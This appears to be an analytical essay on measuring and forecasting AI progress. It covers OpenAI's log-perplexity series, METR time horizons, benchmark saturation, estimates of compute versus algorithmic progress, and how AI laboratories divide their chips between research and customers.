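OpenAI may have used its extra chips for something else. Reasoning training and experiments were taking a growing share of the compute, and neither lowers the log-perplexity of the base model. The models as a whole certainly improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon for GPT-4 as 4 minutes and implies about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, a ninetyfold increase. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster that October.

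Delay probably explains some of it too. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), it is close to common knowledge that OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, OpenAI had more chips than it knew how to use in one good pretraining run, and the gains came quickly once it solved the problem.

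The third possibility is that more compute didn't make base models better. GPT-4.5 is good evidence against this, because OpenAI trained it with about ten times GPT-4's compute and it scored clearly better. More pretraining compute still seems to have lowered loss, but for a while, owning more chips didn't mean that a company did larger pretraining runs.

That only weakly supports using data centres to measure progress, because a forecast of OpenAI's base models from its growing stock of chips would have been wrong for nearly three years.

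OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the pretraining compute for each of the 13 models. Raschka has asked for the same chart with training FLOP instead of dates. If GPT-5.2 used about as much as GPT-4, the flat years mainly reflect how OpenAI chose to use its chips. If it used 20 times as much and scored the same, that would be strong evidence against the case for scaling.

### Why the score began to fall faster

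The break in 2026 matters a lot for forecasts. At the recent rate, OpenAI's models would go from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next window, in a little over five months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI doing the research. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. gw thinks the ordinary explanation is good enough and that METR's post should have included it. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so that gap leaves time for one or more successively larger runs on chips OpenAI already had.

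If gw is right, extending the fast line through 2027 would be a mistake. Unused research ideas and chips can produce rapid improvement only until they run out, and after that the pace would depend on new ideas and new construction. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as its results in mathematics arrived one after another. The fast line covers less than a year, so the figures so far are compatible with both views.

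According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. One version of the objection is that OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained on much more code. A model trained on more Python will predict Python better, even if it is no better at law or biology.

Patel and Han (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. To compare the contributions of better data and better model designs, they trained small models on datasets from different years. They evaluated the models on ten easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because loss would favour models whose training data resembled that text. Data mattered about three times as much as design at that scale, so the main source of improvement was also one that can distort a measure such as loss on a fixed text.

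The best test of Ord's objection so far is indirect but reassuring. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, so a model that was good at predicting code was usually good at predicting the other text too. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and none was OpenAI's, so the result can't rule out a peculiarity of OpenAI's codebase. For instance, if the snapshot is recent, OpenAI's own models may have written part of it, and such code might be unusually easy for their successors to predict.

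OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also have distorted the flat years, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. The new tokenizer has about twice as many different tokens, so it can cut the same text into fewer, longer pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, which raises the score and would hide some real progress. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026.

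Another reason for caution is that the sevenfold acceleration in log-perplexity hasn't come with anything like a sevenfold acceleration in general ability. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the record ECI score rose by about 15 points a year, even though OpenAI's loss had been falling at the new rate for seven of those thirteen months. That is barely faster than the score's average rise since September 2024. Gains from post-training may have slowed as pretraining improved, or the better base models may not have had their full effect yet.

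### How much the score leaves out

Mowshowitz mainly objects that log-perplexity misses at least half of what matters because it measures only pretraining. OpenAI's flat scores support his objection, since nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. A forecaster who saw only this score would have concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had stalled.

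Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's log-perplexity, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and its release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among the 19 models. With log-perplexity held constant, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of that pace would remain if base models stopped getting better at prediction.

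That agrees surprisingly well with Mowshowitz's "at least half". But it is an average over a short period, and the split can change. For OpenAI before 2026, nearly all of the improvement came from outside pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models. Open-weight developers can also train on answers from stronger closed models, which would raise their ECI scores without improving their base models and might make post-training look more productive than it is at the frontier.

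Ivanov also shows how easily a developer could manipulate the score if regulators used it as a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such token in the test data would make the model's log-perplexity infinite, however capable the model was. Regulators would catch something that crude, but subtler tricks might work. A company trying to impress investors could make its model look more capable by training it on code very similar to the test.

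Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they have neither the code nor the base models. The one partial exception is Microsoft, whose MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIが AIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. So two companies can compare models on the same private data if they cooperate, though Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Anthropic or Google might be less willing. Mowshowitz suggests that, as an easier first step, each company could publish its own series, which would at least show whether its models were improving faster than before.

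### Tests that models outgrow

Log-perplexity is one of several direct measures. They differ in how early they can change and in who produces them.

| Measure | When it can first change | Who produces it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | During pretraining | OpenAI | Only with OpenAI's help |
| Public benchmarks | When testers get the model | Many groups | Usually, once the model is on sale |
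| METR's time horizon | When METR gets the model | METR | Partly, as many tasks are private |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | When staff start using a model | Anthropic | No |

Benchmarks are the easiest measure to check, but they also become obsolete the fastest. The best models scored almost nothing on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and by September one scored well over 50%. A test like that is too hard to distinguish between models at first and may be too easy a year later. Second Thoughts points out that nobody can extrapolate future models' benchmark scores if the tests that will challenge them don't exist yet. Progress on one test also doesn't predict progress on another. Someone who followed speech recognition in 2013 could have guessed its scores for 2015, but had no way to know that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

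High scores can also mean less than they seem to. By 2018 language models were beating people on one test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most work. A more recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed those tests. Passing showed that the code worked in the tested cases, but maintainers also care whether it will be easy to maintain.

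The ECI handles saturation by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but it can't correct for abilities that none of them measure. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration of 2024 in four measures of ability and found it in three. The fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed steady progress. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers hadn't been training their models for such conditions. This suggests that part of the acceleration was specific to the kinds of task developers were training for, rather than a general gain in ability.

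METR designed the time horizon to avoid saturation. The measure worked for several years and then saturated too, because METR can't measure a model's horizon without tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR could tell that its horizon was long but couldn't estimate it precisely. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

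That interval covers a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, METR's uncertainty about this one model equals about 15 months of progress. GPT-5.2's estimate of roughly 6 hours, from two months earlier, falls inside the interval. The data couldn't distinguish the sudden acceleration the chart seemed to show from no change. Lee also reports a warning from David Rein of METR that the noise in these estimates is extreme.

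Some critics think the time horizon was misleading even before it ran out of tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer can score every task, that the model never has to deal with other agents, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. He also argues that METR timed too few people, most of them similar to its own staff. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

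Witkin's objection goes too far, at least for the trend. If METR's figures for how long tasks take humans were all five times too high, every model's horizon would also be five times too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The date at which a model reached a given horizon would shift by 2.3 doublings, or about nine months. The objection is much more damaging if the gap between tidy tasks and real work is growing, because then the trend is wrong too.

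METR has a better claim to independence than the developers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that its money comes mainly from philanthropy, and that AI companies give it computing credits but no cash. The companies still decide when METR gets access to a model. They have also competed for the longest time horizon on METR's tests, which gives them a reason to train their models for the kind of task METR uses.

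In July 2026 METR proposed a measure with no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the expenditure horizon, as the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, costing about $2,500. Starting from a version that people had already made more than 20 times faster, GPT-5 made no gain that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was only $3,300.

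The estimate of human costs is very rough, and one contest is a narrow sample of AI research. But the measure directly tests an ability that matters for AGI, and a much better model would score much higher.

### Measuring work inside the laboratories

Measuring AI on real work avoids the artificiality of tests, and in late 2026 developers began to publish some figures on such work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, on technology writer Ramez Naam's blog, compares those figures with the benchmarks. It reports that AI succeeded 80% of the time on internal tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from the ECI and METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

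METR expected some gap because it timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular code might work up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which is a reasonable estimate of the effect of messiness. The essay also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This evidence is weaker because staff choose which tasks to hand over. If they give a better model harder or vaguer tasks, its success rate can stay flat while its ability improves.

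Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks who does the work instead of how long it takes. In September, Anthropic said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Better research should produce better models, so this share could indicate progress earlier than any test of a finished model. However, Anthropic controls the data, decides what counts as leading, and used its own models for the ratings.

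The share of work done by AI is also hard to convert into a speedup. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly and people had done the other 74% at their old pace, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. METR's visit to Anthropic pointed to a larger effect. METR's central estimate was that progress was running at 1.9 times the old pace. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of that acceleration. Without the greater use of AI, the pace would then have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If both sets of figures are right, much of AI's help came in work that people still led, which the 26% figure leaves out.

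METR's explanation is not the only one. The essay on Naam's blog cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration.

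METR had much better access than nostalgebraist, and its staff hadn't expected to find so much acceleration, which counts in its favour. But thezvi notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see why METR thinks the acceleration could continue. The next year of scores should help show which explanation is right. If the acceleration is a late benefit from reasoning training, Anthropic's scores would follow a steeper but straight line, whereas if AI research is speeding itself up, the line should keep bending upwards as Claude takes over more of the work.

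## How much past progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Between 2012 and 2023, AI developers made their training runs far larger and replaced most of their methods. Data centres seem to be a more useful indicator of progress if larger runs caused most of it than if better methods did, so researchers have tried to estimate how much each contributed.

Researchers can estimate compute in FLOP, but algorithms have no natural unit, so they usually work out how much progress compute explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this method to the Solow residual. In the 1950s Robert Solow calculated how much of America's economic growth came from extra labour and machinery, and attributed the remainder to technical change.

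Suppose developers use five times as much compute as they did last year, and last year's methods would have needed fifteen times last year's compute to produce equally good models. Compute accounts for a factor of five, so algorithms account for the remaining factor of three.

The residual includes everything the calculation leaves out. Here that means better data and training tasks as well as better model designs, so "algorithmic" progress is a slightly misleading name. The residual also includes noise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. This happened because two companies with different methods released models close together. Algorithms weren't improving fivefold every month, which would compound to 5¹², or about 240-million-fold,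 a year.

### Three estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published or new scores for predicting Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of English text. They then changed the scaling law so that a model's parameters N and training data D count for more if the model is newer:

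effective N = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year the model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h when physical compute stays the same. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the performance of models they had left out of the fit.

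They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year, which forecasters usually round to three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites two similar figures, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year and an estimate of threefold based on the prices of open models.

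The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, and it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is not true. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that this assumption could bias the result a lot. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, accepts in his article for Epoch AI that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

In December 2025 Ho and colleagues tried another approach, using the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They supposed that

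C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared the same training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. They then worked out b for other models and found that it had risen by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed for a given score was therefore falling by a factor of

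e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

This estimate of algorithmic progress depends entirely on k, which measures how much ability twelve Meta models gained from extra compute. A low k means that compute adds little ability, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. The estimate varies across the three model families. Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold a year.

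The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the author drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier one. The median line implies a 16-fold improvement a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implies 60-fold. He expected about 20-fold improvement the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

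His figures measure how quickly developers can match an ability that another model already has. That can be much easier than reaching it first, because a developer can train a new model on an older model's answers, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with only 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Developers can't use distillation to build the first model at a new level, because there is no better model to copy. The MIRI rate is useful for guessing when a small company will match today's best models, but AGI would have to be better than any of them, so the lower rates are more relevant to its arrival.

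### What the shares tell a forecaster

Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so researchers compare them in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, compute's share of the growth in effective compute is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10) ≈ 59%.

The other estimates give quite different shares. The table also includes Epoch AI's best guess for all training of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

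| What the rate measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 59% | 41% |
| Frontier capability scores | 6 times | 47% | 53% |
| Best guess for all training | 10 times | 41% | 59% |
| Catching up, median | 16 times | 37% | 63% |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60 times | 28% | 72% |

All these shares assume that compute grows fivefold a year, but outsiders have had little reliable data on training compute since 2024. From Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more ECI points. The best score has recently risen by 14 points a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, it would explain 10.5 of those points and leave 3.5 for algorithms. If it only doubled, it would explain 4.5 and leave 9.5. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5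 than for GPT-4.5, so compute's share of that improvement was negative. The 15-point estimate probably also overstates compute's effect, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on the performance target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. Researchers measured progress in image recognition by the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, and found a 44-fold reduction. If the target is easy, early methods can reach it with a bit more compute, so algorithms look unimportant. Older methods might never reach a hard target, which makes algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress.

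Knowing exactly how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms wouldn't settle which indicator is better, because that also depends on which input is harder to predict. Suppose algorithms cause 70% of progress but improve at the same rate every year, while compute growth varies with the supply of chips. A forecaster can assume that algorithms will keep improving at that rate, and should watch the chip supply, because it causes all the variation in progress. If instead compute grows steadily and algorithms improve in bursts, research deserves more attention even if it causes only 30% of progress.

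The residual is also a late indicator. Researchers can calculate it only after models have been trained and tested, so they can't use it to predict a breakthrough. A data centre, by contrast, is visible a year or more before it opens.

The split also wrongly treats compute and algorithms as separate causes. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever innovations wouldn't have happened if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers couldn't have afforded the trial and error behind them. The residual method also counts better data as an algorithmic gain, even though developers buy and build data much as they do other infrastructure. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for a large part of the total.

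### Methods that work better at scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek's methods should be about a million times more efficient. Both are transformers, though, and their designs have a lot in common.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 and later revised, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing improvements. They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers replace a modern part of a model with an older one and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss.

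Most parts made little difference. A small transformer needed 1.44 times as much compute with the 2017 way of encoding word order. It needed 1.87 times as much with normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a sensible range, in its old position. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%.

The combined gains were also smaller than expected. Multiplying the separate effects of four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.6-fold improvement. But when the researchers reversed all four at once, the old-style transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute, probably because the old parts worked better together than they did with new ones. A modern small transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raises that to about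 76 times, compared with the 22,000 times implied by the 2024 estimate for the same period.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. As compute C grew, the avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers. That looks like a small difference, but each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by

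10^(0.093 / 0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4.

When the researchers extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their trend value for notable models in 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain.

Another gain that grows with scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most extra compute for bigger models. With ten times the compute, their formula makes the model 5.4 times bigger and the dataset only 1.9 times bigger. DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended making both about 3.2 times bigger. At 2023 scale, switching to the Chinchilla recipe gave another 3.7-fold gain, assuming developers had been following Kaplan's.

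All the other improvements in the calculation come to a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain comes from the transformer, 16% from the Chinchilla recipe and 12% from everything else. Nearly 90% therefore comes from two innovations whose value depends on how much compute a developer has. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to only a factor of 20.

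As a result, the residual can grow even when no one invents a better algorithm. Suppose a developer keeps the same transformer design and increases its training compute 4.1-fold each year. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The apparent improvement comes from using an existing design at a larger scale.

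Some of the progress usually credited to algorithms could be credited to compute instead. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the standard calculation attributes 56% of progress to compute. If a 63% yearly gain within that threefold improvement came from using existing methods at larger scale, compute's share would be 76%. But the extra 20 percentage points depended on the transformer as well as the chips. More compute would have produced much less progress if the field had still used LSTMs, so there is no single correct way to divide those points between compute and algorithms.

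The size of the effect is very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips introduced in 2017. None used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the pattern to more than 10,000 times as much compute. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The experiments did not include reasoning training.

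Progress since GPT-2 also suggests that small models have gained more than these experiments found. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, at a scale far below the frontier. The move from LSTMs to transformers can't explain any of this gain, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. The figure isn't directly comparable with the experimental results, because software that uses chips more fully shortens training without reducing the FLOP required. Better data may explain much of the remaining difference.

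### Two formulas that fit the same history

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues explain why this matters for forecasts. The usual residual method assumes that

C = A × T,

where C is an index of AI capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. A tenfold improvement in algorithms then always has the same effect as ten times more compute. They contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

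C = min(A, T) × T.

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

| Training compute T | Algorithms A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The two formulas give identical results when compute and algorithms improve together, as they mostly have, so no one could tell from that history alone which is right. In the last row, developers stop adding compute but keep improving their algorithms. Capability then rises tenfold under A × T but not at all under min(A, T) × T. Anyone forecasting what happens when compute growth slows has to choose one of these assumptions or something in between.

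Cunningham and colleagues say Gundlach's team has shown "conclusively" that A × T is wrong. The claim is reasonable if it means only that some methods gain more from scale than others, but we don't know how much this matters at the frontier. Epoch AI, which reviewed an earlier version of the experiments, finds the case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same finding. Developers may have found methods that work best in large training runs because they could afford large runs and wanted to improve them. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Economists call this directed technical change. If this explanation is right, past algorithmic progress depended on scale, but future progress might not have to.

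Speed contests provide some support for this explanation. In the contest METR used for its expenditure horizon, people found large gains at a fixed small scale because the rules rewarded that. Those gains don't show that researchers could do the same for a frontier model, where each experiment costs far more and the goal is a new ability rather than a score that models have already reached.

### The compute that research needs

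Algorithms would depend on data centres in another way if researchers needed large experiments to discover them. Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations shows that the original experiments usually weren't large. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. Their inventors didn't have to train a model to check that it would be as good, though they sometimes needed many chips for a short test.

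But these requirements are growing. The speed of the hardware behind each innovation has risen 2.1-fold a year, while computing speed per dollar has risen only 1.3-fold, so researchers have spent more as well as benefited from cheaper chips. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 that needs significant compute will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Those chips could do that much work in roughly a month at 40% of their 16-bit speed. A gigawatt site with 700,000 H100s could run 700 such projects at once.

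Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his figures cover the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, and finding out whether an idea works at full scale can take much more. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ideas that work at large scale can also fail in small tests. Someone who tested reasoning training on GPT-2 in 2019, for example, might have given up on it.

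OpenAI was already using most of its compute for experiments in 2024, but nobody has established whether extra researchers could make up for fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues say one attempt to measure this from historical prices and spending was inconclusive.

### The missing experiment

The most useful result for the infrastructure view is that a transformer's advantage grows with compute, because it means more chips can make existing algorithms more valuable. A forecaster who counts chips therefore learns something about algorithmic progress too. The growing cost of research also supports this view. But abilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do. The 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 is also hard to explain if better methods help only in ever larger runs.

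A laboratory could test this directly by taking its training recipes from 2019, 2023 and 2026 and training models with each at several compute budgets, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP. It would need to test all the models on the same unseen text and practical tasks, and to change the data and the model design separately. At $2 per chip-hour, the largest run for each recipe would cost about $1.4 million on H100s, which is a lot for a university but very little for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute.

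If the 2026 recipe needed a fiftieth of the compute at every budget, algorithmic progress could continue even if developers stopped building larger data centres. But if the saving grew from fivefold at the smallest budget to 500-fold at the largest, the value of new methods would depend heavily on larger data centres, and the case for infrastructure as the better indicator would be much stronger.

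That experiment would measure how much compute a method needs once researchers have found it, but not how much compute they need to find the next one. To measure the latter, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. As a much cheaper substitute, they propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

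## Where the new computing capacity goes, and whether the largest builders lead

A data centre can bring AGI closer only if someone uses its chips to develop better models. The owner may instead use them to choose adverts or answer customers' questions, or rent them to another company.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but not all of them were running, because installation takes time. About 16 million were running if chips took three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they took six. Epoch AI's later figures put the three companies' combined total at 3.55 million, which is 22% of the 16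 million or 30% of the 12 million.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that the data centres it rented had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. That gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and chip rental prices, and got 1.64 million.

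Anthropic's figure of 1.19 million is less certain because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, or the memo could be wrong.

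Google is harder to estimate because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares chips with the rest of the company. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs DeepMind's models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, so its share of the total is

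0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 46%,

or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Since those two percentages are largely guesswork, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

Meta's laboratory had about 1 million chips, roughly half of the company's working total. Much of the rest ran recommender systems, the models that determine which posts and adverts people see on Instagram and Facebook. These systems are large transformers that run on the same kind of chip as a chatbot. They make Meta a lot of money but have little to do with AGI.

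Together the five laboratories had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million. Epoch AI thinks the other users probably include smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, and people working on video, biology and robotics. Some of that work could contribute to AGI, but the companies most likely to build it had only a minority of the world's AI chips.

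### What a laboratory does with its chips

Even a laboratory uses only a small part of its compute to train the models it releases. Epoch AI used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors to work out how the company divided its compute spending in 2024.

| Use of compute at OpenAI, 2024 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
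| Running models for customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs by adding up the costs for the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The biggest was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, so GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the top row. The other rows depend on documents from September 2024, so their figures for the last three months of that year are projections.

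Other companies divide their research compute in a similar way. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to disclose their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs' share of the computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

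A forecaster should count both research rows of the table as work toward better models, but the balance between research and customers can change quickly. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Total spending grew 2.4 times, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. Research spending grew only 1.6 times, from about $5 billion to $8 billion, while spending on customers more than quadrupled. A forecaster who looked only at the total would have thought research spending was growing much faster than it was.

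Anthropic's accounts leave the same question open for 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, 382% more than a year earlier. Revenue grew much faster, rising from about $0.67 to $1.71 per dollar of this spending. Anthropic may be serving customers more cheaply, charging them more per unit of compute, or giving them a larger share of its chips.

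If each dollar of revenue requires 40 cents of compute, serving customers used $6.8 billion of the $9.9 billion and left $3.1 billion for research. At 20 cents, research got $6.5 billion. Assuming the same cost per dollar of revenue a year earlier, research spending grew by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, while total spending grew by a factor of 4.8. If serving customers has become cheaper, research spending grew faster than that. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much of its compute spending went to research.

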